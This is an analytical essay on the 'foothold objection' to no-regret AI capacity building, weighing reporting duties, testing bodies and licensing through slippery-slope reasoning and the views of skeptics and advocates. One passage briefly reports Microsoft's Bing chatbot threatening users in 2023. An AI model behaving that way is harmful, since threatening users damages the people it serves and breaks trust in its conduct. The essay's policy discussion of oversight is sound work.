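# The Foothold Objection to No-Regret AI Capacity Building

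## What is no-regret AI capacity building, and why are skeptics expected to accept it?

No-regret AI capacity building means giving a government the staff, information, testing tools and legal channels it would need to act on advanced AI, without yet restricting what anyone may build or release. A measure is "no-regret" if it is worth doing even when the danger it prepares for never arrives. Supporters therefore present capacity building as acceptable to both sides of the argument over AI risk, including people who think dangerous AI is a fantasy or a very distant prospect. Critics who raise the foothold objection argue that these institutions, once they exist, make later restrictions more likely or come to protect the largest AI companies, giving skeptics reason to regret having agreed to them.

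### Where the phrase comes from

"No regrets" began as a slogan in climate policy. James Baker, then US Secretary of State, gave a speech on January 30, 1989 urging "no regrets" actions, which the history blog All Our Yesterdays, in *Jan 30, 1989*, describes as things governments would do anyway for their other benefits. In its 1995 summary for policymakers, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined no-regrets measures as those whose benefits, such as cheaper energy and less local pollution, equal or exceed their cost to society, excluding the benefits of limiting climate change. Adaptation planners, who prepare for a changed climate instead of trying to prevent one, adopted the same test. Stéphane Hallegatte, in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009), recommended strategies that "yield benefits even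 in absence of climate change". Fixing leaky water pipes would pass, since it saves water in any climate.

This strict sense differs from a looser one. Let C be the cost of a measure, B the benefit it brings whether or not the danger is real, p the probability that the danger is real, and L the loss the measure would then prevent. The strict test is B ≥ C. The loose test is B + pL ≥ C, which is how one decides whether to buy insurance. Somebody who sets p at zero has no reason to accept a measure that passes only the loose test. The IPCC kept the two apart, treating risk aversion and precaution as reasons to go "beyond no regrets". Others, such as the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN, 2022), have been less careful. Its working definition, agreed with two UN agencies, also admits measures that merely "increase adaptive capacities", which makes capacity building no-regret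 almost by definition.

The insurance sense has always had critics. *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets* (Adler, Crews and colleagues, 2000), a free-market pamphlet on climate policy, objected that insurance is a bad buy when the premiums cost more than the protection is worth. The Coastal Wiki, a reference site on coastal management, sets a condition that bears directly on AI: a measure is no-regret only if it does not lock in future choices. C therefore has to include what a measure leads to, such as the greater flood losses that can follow when a sea wall encourages people to build behind it.

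### The institutions, and the power each one carries

One of the three kinds of institution at issue is a reporting duty, which obliges companies to give information to a government body. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, proposed one for the companies building the most advanced AI systems. They would have had to report, among other things, the results of their internal safety tests and how they protect their model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model).

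An evaluation body tests models but cannot forbid their release. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best-known example, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two have jointly tested models before release and shared results.

Examples of a licensing-ready agency are harder to find. Such an agency would have the people, information and procedures to run a licensing system, and lack only the legal power. The closest thing to a blueprint is *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance published in April. It says governments should hire more first-rate AI experts than current rules require, and suggests a "reserve corps" of private-sector specialists whom the US government could call on in an emergency. The essay argues against introducing licensing now, but an agency with that reserve of talent, a flow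 of company reports and a testing laboratory would have most of what it needed to run a licensing system.

How much these institutions matter depends on the legal instruments in their hands. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a study from Stanford, compare disclosure, registration, auditing and licensing. With disclosure split into its public and confidential forms, the differences look like this:

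| Instrument | What the company must do | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duty | Publish information | The same view as everyone else |
| Reporting duty | Send information to a government body | Confidential detail |
| Registration | Put itself or its models on an official list | Knowledge of who is active, and grounds to act against the unlisted |
| Auditing | Let an examiner check its claims | Some assurance that the claims are true |
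| Licensing | Obtain permission first | The power to refuse, attach conditions or revoke |

The large step is from registration to licensing. Under licensing, an activity is illegal until an official approves it, whereas Guha and colleagues describe registration as closer to ticking a box. They also warn that the distinction is often blurry. American pesticide "registration" depends on a detailed weighing of costs and benefits by the Environmental Protection Agency, so it is in effect a license. All medical device makers register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but some riskier devices also need approval before sale. Most proposals for registering AI models would ban the use of unregistered ones.

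Regulators can also have legal powers that they don't use. American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, with penalties of thousands of dollars a day for lateness. In one sample that Guha and colleagues cite, almost 55% of trials were in violation, and officials had shied away from punishing anyone. For a skeptic, this is both reassuring and worrying, because a reporting duty may be a formality without staff to enforce it, but capacity building supplies those staff.

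### The lead-time argument

Winter and Bullock build their case on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone develops transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows with any confidence what such systems will be capable of, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them.
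3. A technology of that importance, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. The institutions that could provide the oversight take years to build.

The fourth assumption is the reason for governments to prepare now. They have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways of testing models and handling company secrets, and draft legal authorities that will survive changes in the technology. If they start only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Under the second assumption, rules written too early tend to miss their target, so governments should restrict later, if at all. For example, the personal computer made the 1992 American law on home audio taping mostly obsolete almost at once.

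Part of the argument is aimed at people who dislike regulation. Winter and Bullock warn that an unprepared government could regulate too harshly once people realize how much is about to change, or could regulate incompetently and hurt the industry without helping the public. In a shorter restatement in July, Bullock (2026) adds that if rapid progress leads the public to demand rules, the companies themselves may prefer a state that can act in a targeted way.

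Winter and Bullock begin with measures on information: federal reporting duties, transparency duties like those California and New York have passed, an auditing regime once the first two are in place, and protection for employees who disclose serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. They also want governments to build secure channels for sharing information between agencies and with allies, and to pay for model evaluations, beginning in the US with a statute, more money and a wider mandate for CAISI. They propose voluntary security standards to help companies protect model weights from theft, and changes to hiring rules to help agencies compete for talent. They think Congress should hold off on broad preemption, the cancelling of state AI laws by federal law, until it has decided what should replace those laws. They leave out wider emergency powers because they fear abuse.

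One item on the list differs from the rest because it gives agencies power as well as information. Winter and Bullock want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models count as "frontier" models, the most capable ones of their time, because thresholds fixed in statute go out of date. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. The argument about thresholds is a good one, but Winter and Bullock concede that it is reasonable to worry about unaccountable officials deciding whom the rules cover.

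Winter and Bullock expect taxpayers to bear the cost and the burden on AI companies to be "negligible". Their main example is the BIS proposal, which the government dropped after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They report that no affected company objected to the basic idea during the public comment period, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports and stressed secure handling. The email estimate leaves out the work of preparing the reports' contents. That extra work is probably small for companies that already run such tests, so the estimate is flippant but roughly right for that one rule. It is little help in judging the burden of audits, which they themselves call "not quite as light-touch".

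Most of this is insurance rather than no-regret in the strict sense. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit because even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify a measure's cost "a thousand times over". Taken literally, that makes the benefit of success 20,000 times the cost, so the spending would break even with a one-in-20,000 chance of success. These figures shouldn't be treated as estimates, but they show that the argument depends almost entirely on pL and hardly at all on B. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this when they say the policies would "mostly be redundant" if AI progress levelled off.

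Winter and Bullock are addressing skeptics who think transformative AI is unlikely. Bullock says he will not try to persuade readers who are certain it is hype, because his argument requires some chance of transformative AI, though "even a small chance" is enough. The argument also requires counting all the downsides. The only one he and Winter think worth worrying about is harm to innovation, which they estimate at close to zero. That estimate is wrong if the new institutions later bring restrictions, a risk they hope oversight by elected officials will contain.

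### Rules that produce evidence

A second argument for many of the same measures is based on the lack of evidence about AI risks rather than on lead times. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to politicians and researchers who wanted compelling evidence of risk before governments committed to far-reaching AI policy. It argues that this evidence will not emerge on its own, because much of it belongs to companies with no interest in publishing it. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

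They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a required nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to go ahead with process regulation, because the purpose of process regulation is to produce evidence.

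Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures:

- a national AI governance institute, and registration of frontier models;
- documentation of each model's basic facts and intended behavior, internal and third-party risk assessments, plans for reducing risk, monitoring after release, security, computing resources and shutdown procedures;
- access to those documents for the public (redacted) and the authorities (in full), and power for courts to compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers;
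- labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection, and incident reporting.

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place. The United States had one, its governance institute, and had proposed parts of two more.

Skeptics have to concede less to accept this argument than the lead-time argument, only that we know too little. But it is weaker on the downsides of regulation. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible" because it amounts to companies occasionally doing paperwork that regulators never meant them to do. Guha and colleagues worry that registration could burden the independent and open-source researchers who supply much of what outsiders know about large models, and so leave the government less informed than before. Process regulation is also meant to change how companies behave. Casper and colleagues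 want companies to record dangers in documents that a court can later read, precisely because this will push them to take more care. That may be good policy, but it creates legal exposure as well as changing conduct.

Proponents of no-regret capacity building respond briefly to the fear of a slippery slope. They say that if process rules lead to substantive ones, it will be because the information those rules produced persuaded policymakers. A skeptic who trusts policymakers to read evidence well can accept that answer, but it will confirm the worry for a skeptic who doesn't.

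### What the skeptics accept

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the most useful test case because they reject the premise of the insurance argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. They consider "superintelligence", as usually conceived, incoherent. They also deny that anyone can put a meaningful probability on AI catastrophe, so they would not accept even a small value of p in the insurance calculation.

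Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a leading goal, and they use the term "no regret" themselves. They favor resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it, and sort policies for it into four groups, three of which they call no-regret. Policies in these three groups include more technical expertise in government, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, research funding, early warning systems, duties to report adverse events, and protection for whistleblowers. Much of this is also on Winter and Bullock's list, but the reasons differ. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, which is close to the strict test.

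They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who may hold powerful AI. Their examples are licenses to build or distribute models, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge is already too widespread for such limits to hold, and that trying to enforce them would concentrate the market and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They also argue, on grounds of liberty, that a state should not restrict people on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say this principle applies to licensing but not to research funding.

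In their fourth group of policies, they cautiously support having several regulators, perhaps in competition, rather than "putting one regulator in charge of everything". Guha and colleagues likewise recommend adverse-event reporting and government oversight of third-party audits, and advise against creating a new AI super-agency. So these skeptics accept much of the information-gathering and the expertise, but their support does not extend to a single well-staffed body that could start licensing on short notice.

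Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026, in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They list three features of such action: it restricts people based on anticipated harm, it burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Voluntary testing of models before release ranks low on this scale, and they think it could give defenders more time if done well. They also see transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who fear AI far more than they do.

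Kapoor and Narayanan say that anyone proposing measures further up the scale should state in advance where they would stop, for example, whether they would restrict open-weight models or require approval for each new release. If proponents cannot say, it is reasonable to expect their demands to keep growing as AI improves.

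## What is the foothold objection, and who makes it?

Set out in full, the foothold objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Capacity building leaves something lasting behind, such as expert staff, a flow of information from companies and working procedures for testing models.
2. Once these things exist, it becomes more likely that the government will (a) restrict what companies may build or release, or (b) adopt rules that protect incumbents, the few companies that already lead the market.
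3. If dangerous AI never arrives, those restrictions and protections do more harm than good.
4. A measure is no-regret only if its benefits cover its costs in a world without the danger, and its costs include whatever it leads to.

**Conclusion:** capacity-building measures are not no-regret, unless their other benefits are large enough to cover the added harm.

Supporters have little reason to dispute the first premise, since they want lasting capacity. The fourth is the strict test from climate policy with knock-on effects counted. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, which compares what would happen with and without the new institution. Let q be the probability that harmful rules come later and H the loss they would cause. The strict test, B ≥ C, then becomes B ≥ C + Δ(qH), where Δ(qH) is the expected loss with the institution minus the expected loss without it. If the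 same rules would have come anyway, the extra term is zero and the objection fails. If an unprepared government would have written worse rules, the term is negative, and the skeptic has a reason to support the institution.

Branches (a) and (b) of the second premise need separate evidence. A testing body that never blocks a model could still help incumbents, for example if large customers began to insist on its approval and only rich companies could afford the process. A government could also impose restrictions that incumbents hate.

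"Foothold" is a descriptive label for an objection that critics phrase in different ways, writing of slippery slopes, unaccountable regulators and hammers that go looking for nails. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) warns against fixes that simply hand policymakers "a very large hammer labeled 'AI.'"

### Critics who doubt the danger

In October 2024, AI companies asked Congress to write the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, into law. Paul Winfree, a budget official in the first Trump White House, responded in National Review with *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*. He objected that Congress had not created the institute or approved any money for it. By his account, it had taken $10 million from a fund for upgrading government technology and appeared to be benefiting from another $337 million meant for rural broadband.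 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the institute's leading staff members, had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%, and Winfree complained that such "apocalyptic thinking" had infiltrated government.

Winfree's article contains both branches of the objection. He calls the institute an "unaccountable new regulator" and the companies' letter "classic regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was steering a public body toward its own interests. But the institute only did evaluations, and he does not point to anything it had restricted. His fear makes more sense as a prediction about what the institute would become with Congress's backing. His complaint about its legality is also in tension with his advice, because Congress could have fixed the legal problem by passing the statute he wanted it to reject.

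Even so, a small effect is enough for the second premise. If a rule would cost the economy $1 billion, a one-percentage-point rise in its chance of being adopted adds an expected loss of $10 million, as much as the institute's diverted technology money.

Some people who doubt the danger make a different objection. *Rules for Robots*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, treats existential risk from AI as hypothetical, though worth evaluating. It argues that proposals for a federal AI agency or for licensing lack evidence that a problem exists and that the remedy would work. It says officials should demonstrate a problem before they define a goal and compare solutions. This is an objection to acting without evidence, so it leaves room for a body that only gathers evidence. The paper even lists, among the risks of AI, that technology will outpace regulators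 and leave them "ill-equipped".

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, makes the best-known general case for leaving AI alone. He defends "permissionless innovation", under which, as Winter and Bullock describe it, the government would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through "soft law". *AI Governance on the Ground vs on the Books* (2022), a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, to which Thierer contributes, defines soft law as schemes that create expectations for innovators without legal mandates, such as guidelines and agency workshops. It presents them as a complement to formal regulation and sometimes a substitute for it. Someone with this view could welcome testing standards from a body like CAISI, provided they stay voluntary.

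Winter and Bullock reply that support for permissionless innovation usually depends on a tacit assumption that AI will not become very powerful. They point out that few people would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. This is a fair reply to someone who opposes all AI regulation in every future, but it doesn't answer the foothold objection, which concerns the future in which AI turns out to be ordinary and the institutions already exist.

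### Critics who accept the danger and distrust the state

Other critics think AI could be very dangerous but still don't want governments to prepare to control it. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, recognizes two main risks: people misusing AI, and AI systems acting against human interests (misalignment). He argues that governments are bad at managing both. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after any one politician's term, so officials have weak incentives to prevent it. They have much stronger incentives to win arms races and do favors for small, well-organized groups. On his reading of nuclear history, governments cracked down on civilian uses while racing each other to build nuclear weapons.

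Tabarrok's other example is closer to a foothold. In the 1970s American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. He argues that the law now obstructs decarbonization, partly because oil and gas have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack. He expects AI safety campaigners to do no better, especially since many want a similar permit system for AI models.

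The parallel applies to reporting duties as well as permits, because NEPA does not itself ban any project. It requires information to be produced, and much of the delay arises because the study has to be finished before the project can go ahead. A reporting duty for AI companies would carry the same risk if they had to wait for officials to accept a report before releasing a model. The comparison is much weaker if they can submit the report and proceed without waiting.

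Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong, but believe that a world without it is "even more doomed". Another commenter asked whether companies that care about next quarter's profits would do any better. Tabarrok answered that owners do care about the future because it affects what their assets will sell for, which is why a retiring farmer doesn't exhaust the soil in his last season. A third reader asked why, if governments reliably neglect safety, a member of Biden's cabinet had wanted Christiano in a senior post. For this reader, the appointment that alarmed Winfree was evidence in the government's favor.

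Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, distrusts the state about as much as Tabarrok does, but one of his arguments shows why the farmer is a poor guide to catastrophes. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), Ball imagines a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion at the time, so it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm, and its share price would never reflect most of the loss.

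Ball has been moving toward a limited role for government for some time. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, but warned that "regulation invites path dependency," meaning that early rules could lock society into a bad arrangement. He opposed the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, which consists mostly of transparency duties. Earlier in 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* proposed that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

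By May 2026 Ball still opposed "literally almost all AI regulation" and remained skeptical that AI itself would try to kill anyone, but he made an exception for regulation aimed at catastrophic misuse. He expects national security officials to try to monopolize frontier AI once they understand what it can do, and he thinks libertarians who deny the risks gain only "a little time". He would rather have skeptics of state power help define the state's role early and keep it narrow by placing private institutions between the government and the AI companies.

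This turns the foothold objection around. If the state is going to intervene anyway, refusing it a foothold only means that it intervenes in a panic. That same month, Ball and Frazier applied the idea to model testing in *Kicking the Tires* (2026). They proposed that companies voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with a new model before release, and argued that a voluntary scheme was the most likely to keep a mandatory one "off the table". The scheme the White House adopted in June did not reassure Ball. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he described it as de facto licensing, meaning that the program was officially voluntary but companies in practice had to wait for government approval.

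Ball's preference for private institutions has its own foothold problem. In a response to one of Ball's posts, Stout examines proposals to give companies benefits, such as legal protection, if independent organizations verify their safety. These verifiers would need licenses, access to company systems, and authority to demand information and revoke certificates, so the arrangement would reorganize state oversight "around a new set of intermediaries" instead of replacing it. Winter and Bullock, who like the idea of verifiers, agree that a capable government office would have to supervise them. Stout prefers clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, perhaps with identity checks on customers who want the most sensitive capabilities.

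The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worries mainly about who will later control the regulators. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), he argues that terms like "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are vague enough for a power-hungry leader to redefine. Officials could label an AI system an autonomy risk for refusing an improper government order on moral grounds, then block its release. He cites as a precedent the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials threatened to repurpose two laws, one written to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of military hardware and the other to direct steel production during the Korean War.

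### Do the advocates want more?

Critics often suspect that light measures are the opening move in a longer campaign. Some advocates are open about this. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a British campaign group, proposes turning UK AISI into a statutory regulator with three kinds of license:

- a training license for anyone building a model with more than 10^25 computing operations;
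- a compute license for cloud providers and data centers above a certain capacity;
- an application license for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they don't significantly increase its capabilities.

The regulator would also enforce bans on superintelligent AI and on AI systems that improve other AI systems, and its board could order a model to be shut down. ControlAI says the British government has already promised to make AISI a statutory body. That promise covers only part of what ControlAI wants, because a statutory body need not be a licensing authority.

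Some people in the United States share this hope. An executive order of June 2026 invited companies to submit frontier models for government testing before release, and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Iris Liu asks whether the order is the first layer of soft law "that will eventually build towards concrete statutes". She wants it to be, but fears that the administration will leave the voluntary scheme in place indefinitely. Thierer's camp, by contrast, values soft law because it can substitute for statutes.

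An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, comes closer to describing a foothold. It argues that the order's main flaw is that it does not make testing mandatory. Compulsory approval had looked unworkable because it was hard to measure what a model can do, but the article says the order solves that problem for cybersecurity, leaving only "a political choice". If so, building the capacity to test removes a practical objection to requiring the tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also endorsed a staged plan. According to Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, companies would at first share their models voluntarily with a standards body, and a further step would follow once the assessment method had been shown to work.

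Other advocates of stronger rules worry that light measures will prevent them. In *Against AI Half Measures* (2025), Hartzog, Richards and colleagues call transparency "only a first step" and want legal duties of loyalty and care, with outright bans on the most dangerous systems. They describe transparency as "stackable", meaning that lawmakers can build on it. But they also fear that transparency alone gives the impression that lawmakers have done enough, while companies reduce it to ticking boxes. Ball and Frazier predict much the same effect but welcome it. People who want opposite outcomes therefore agree that a mild measure can reduce the pressure for a harsh one, which would lower q. Neither group gives evidence of how often this happens.

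Winter and Bullock don't fit the suspicion that supporters of capacity building want a foothold for stricter rules. They oppose licensing for now, and they think a treaty banning frontier AI development or a moratorium on data centers would be bad policy. But they also ask readers who favor stricter rules to support their program "even as you continue to advocate for more ambitious proposals". A skeptic who joins the coalition will therefore have partners who see the agreed measures as a first step.

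An advocate's intention shows that somebody will push for more, but it is weak evidence that the push will succeed or that the new institution will make success more likely. ControlAI would campaign for licensing even if UK AISI did not exist, so the second premise depends on how much easier its campaign becomes when there is a staffed laboratory to convert. Intentions matter more when they belong to the people drafting the statute or running the agency, since they can shape what the agency does next.

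A modest policy can also grow beyond what its advocates intended. Winter and Bullock cannot bind the officials who inherit the institutions they recommend, and the legislators who passed the Korean War statute were not thinking of AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates to say in advance where they would stop. This is useful because it exposes plans for expansion, but a sincere answer binds only the person who gives it.

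### "Giving the Government a Hammer"

Winter and Bullock raise the objection to their own position under the heading "Giving the Government a Hammer". They write that more capacity for dramatic regulation could make such regulation more likely, "perhaps prematurely or unwisely", and that regulators who have hammers might "hallucinate nails". They call this a legitimate concern and admit they can't promise that nobody will abuse new powers.

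They reply that the measures they propose are ways of learning and hiring, not "weighty substantive authorities that lend themselves to abuse". They also say that deliberately weakening regulators is a short-sighted way to prevent overregulation. Instead, they say, elected branches should supervise the agencies, with Congress and the White House doing so in the United States and the European Parliament supervising the EU's AI Office.

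The first part answers only half of the objection, because it shows that a reporting duty does little damage by itself, but the critics object to what comes after it. Winter and Bullock have good reason to take that complaint seriously, since their own argument against early licensing is that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". They don't explain why reporting duties and testing bodies would be less sticky.

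Elected oversight is a sensible defense against an agency that exceeds its instructions. It helps much less when the elected branch wants the restriction, and the White House is one of the two overseers Winter and Bullock name. Winfree complained that the White House had created the AI Safety Institute without Congress. In the Anthropic dispute, a department under the president's control was making the threats. Winter and Bullock discuss that dispute under a separate objection about abuse of power. There they propose leaving out emergency powers and requiring governments to use AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Both ideas limit what an abusive government could do, but neither helps against a restriction that is lawful but unwise.

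Congress is a more independent check, though a slow one. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, and argue from this that a broad ban on state AI laws would be hard to undo. A statute that gave an agency too much power would also be hard to undo. But gridlock also protects the skeptic, since an evaluation body cannot lawfully become a licensing authority until Congress passes a law. That protection holds only if presidents can't get the same result under existing laws. Ball and Frazier reviewed the most likely of these laws in May 2026 and found no clear authority for compulsory testing, but a president who disagrees can act before the courts rule.

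Winter and Bullock's warning about unprepared governments is a better reply to the objection. On this view, capacity may raise q, the probability of later rules, but it lowers H, the harm from them, because informed officials write narrower rules. If capacity halved that harm, the probability would have to more than double before the skeptic was worse off. Neither Winter and Bullock nor the critics estimate either effect.

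## How could a reporting duty or a testing body lead to restrictions?

A mild law can make a harsher one more likely in several ways, some of which work even if nobody changes their mind. Volokh (2003) gives the fullest account in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. He counts as a slippery slope any case in which a decision you might like makes others materially more likely to later make one you oppose. The two decisions need not resemble each other. The later one need not be inevitable or even very likely, as Rizzo and Whitman (2003) also stress in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*. The second premise of the foothold objection is a claim of this kind.

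### From gun registration to confiscation

Volokh's main example is the fear that a government that makes people register their guns will later take the guns away. He describes six routes:

1. People come to see gun ownership as a privilege that the government grants and may withdraw.
2. Registration looks too minor to fight over, and so does each small step after it.
3. The victory makes supporters of gun control look strong, which helps them win the next vote.
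4. The paperwork puts some people off buying guns, leaving fewer voters with a gun to lose.
5. The register tells the police which houses to search, so confiscation becomes cheaper.
6. The register may also give the police legal grounds to search those houses, whereas the US Constitution forbids them to search every home.

Only two of the routes seem fairly plausible to Volokh. Both work through the register itself, and neither depends on anyone's opinion of guns. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though he says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause it.

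### Making the next step cheaper

Volokh uses an invented example about street cameras to show how a lower cost can change the result of a vote. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras. Another 20% want cameras only if the police erase the tapes soon and don't use face recognition. The remaining 60% want cameras with a permanent archive and face recognition. In each of the last two groups, 30% think cameras cost too much.

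A proposal for the full system would get 42% of the vote and fail, while a proposal for basic cameras would get 56% and pass. Once the city has bought the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and the full system wins with 60%. The moderates who voted for basic cameras have then helped to bring about the full system, which they wanted to avoid.

Volokh suggests asking how much information, equipment, experience and legal power a measure would give the government. A reporting duty gives it information about who trains the largest models and how they test them, which a licensing office would need to know whom to license. A testing body gives it equipment and people experienced in using it. A reporting statute also gives it some legal power, because the statute has to define which models it covers and what happens to companies that don't comply. With these in place, Congress could create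 a licensing system through a fairly short amendment.

People who oppose later restrictions might decide, as Volokh puts it, that the government "ought not learn how to efficiently do bad things". That reasoning would count against Winter and Bullock's measures, which they defend as ways for the government to learn and hire.

However, the mechanism is probably weaker for AI than for guns. The main practical obstacle to confiscating guns is the difficulty of finding them, and a register removes most of it. Much of the burden of AI licensing would come from delays for developers and their customers, which an experienced laboratory could shorten but not eliminate. The camera example also depends on the 18% of voters who like the full system but object to its price. If most opponents of AI licensing object on principle, making it cheaper won't change their minds.

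Restrictions can also follow when people ignore the first law. Volokh imagines voters who think a marijuana ban is slightly unwise but an unenforced ban is worse, because it leads people to disrespect the law. They would vote against a ban, but once one existed, they would vote to enforce it strictly. With AI, late or incomplete reports could lead to inspections, then to fines, and finally to a rule that no company may release a model until officials have accepted its report, which would in effect be licensing. But enforcement doesn't always tighten. American officials, for example, have been lenient about late clinical-trial results.

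### Attitudes, small steps, power and momentum

Laws can also change opinions. Someone who knows nothing about peyote might reasonably infer from the ban that the drug is dangerous, since Congress presumably asked experts. Volokh expects this to happen most on complicated subjects, where few people have strong feelings and most trust the legal system. Frontier AI is complicated, so voters might infer from a reporting duty that the models it covers are dangerous, even if legislators passed it only because they didn't know whether that was true. Once people forget the original debate, campaigners can also give the law a broader justification. But a testing body could reduce public support for restrictions if it found one model after another to be harmless.

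Small steps succeed because people pay little attention to them. Volokh points out that busy voters ignore minor changes and that reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh in a series. An AI reporting duty could expand through many such changes, such as a lower threshold, more frequent reports, or another category of test. If an agency sets the threshold, as Winter and Bullock recommend, it can lower it without a vote in the legislature. But small steps work this way only if opponents don't push back. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh adds that insistent opponents can more easily block a law when its supporters are half-hearted. Large AI companies have lawyers to read every amendment, but most independent researchers don't, so an agency could more easily increase the researchers' burdens gradually.

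A first step can also change who has influence. Volokh notes that when a legislature creates a bureaucracy, the bureaucracy's employees gain a stake in its growth. He also gives an example in which half of voters own handguns. If 80% of owners and 25% of non-owners oppose a handgun ban, it fails with 52.5% of voters against it. If costly safety classes then reduce owners to 40% of voters, opposition falls to 47% and the ban can pass. An AI testing program would create a constituency of officials, private evaluators and compliance staff. They would be a weak lobby against companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, unless some of those companies took their side.

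Momentum depends on how strong a movement looks. Legislators can only guess how much a vote will hurt them politically, so they notice which movements have been winning. Volokh recalls that after the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, then-Representative Charles Schumer announced that the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. Successful movements also have paid staff who would rather start a new campaign than lose their jobs. An AI reporting law passed over the industry's objections would similarly make its supporters look strong. A law that the industry broadly accepts, as it seems to have accepted the idea behind the BIS proposal, would be much weaker evidence of their strength.

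These mechanisms have different symptoms, so the evidence could support one and count against another:

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Legislators who called licensing unworkable start to support it, citing the new tests or reports | Licensing bills do no better in places with a testing body |
| Changed attitudes | In survey experiments, people who learn of a reporting law become more favorable to licensing | Their views don't move, or reassuring test results reduce support |
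| Small steps | An agency repeatedly widens its rules and hardly anyone comments | Companies and researchers contest each change and defeat some |
| Political power | Officials and private evaluators lobby for compulsory testing and win votes | They stay neutral, or lobby and lose |
| Momentum | Legislators switch to supporting stricter bills soon after a contested reporting law passes | Stricter bills stall because legislators think they have done enough |

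Most of the evidence in the middle column could have another explanation, such as a frightening accident. Volokh left detailed case studies out of his article because it is hard to tell whether a later law would have passed anyway. Comparing similar states or countries with and without a testing body would help most.

Volokh also concentrates on legislatures and courts, and says he has not looked closely at executive decisions. This is a serious gap for AI, because CAISI began without a statute and the voluntary testing program of June 2026 came from an executive order. A president who wants to restrict AI under existing law doesn't have to persuade cost-conscious legislators first, but does need staff who can carry out the order. An existing laboratory may therefore matter more to a president than to Congress.

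### Objections to slippery-slope arguments

Critics say that slippery-slope arguments reject good decisions merely because somebody will have to make a careful distinction later. Reporting is plainly different from licensing, they argue, so we can accept one and refuse the other. Volokh replies that the people who draw the later line may not be the people who took the first step, so the question is where they are likely to draw it. He similarly answers the objection that a democracy able to stop now will also be able to stop later by saying that a majority may no longer want to.

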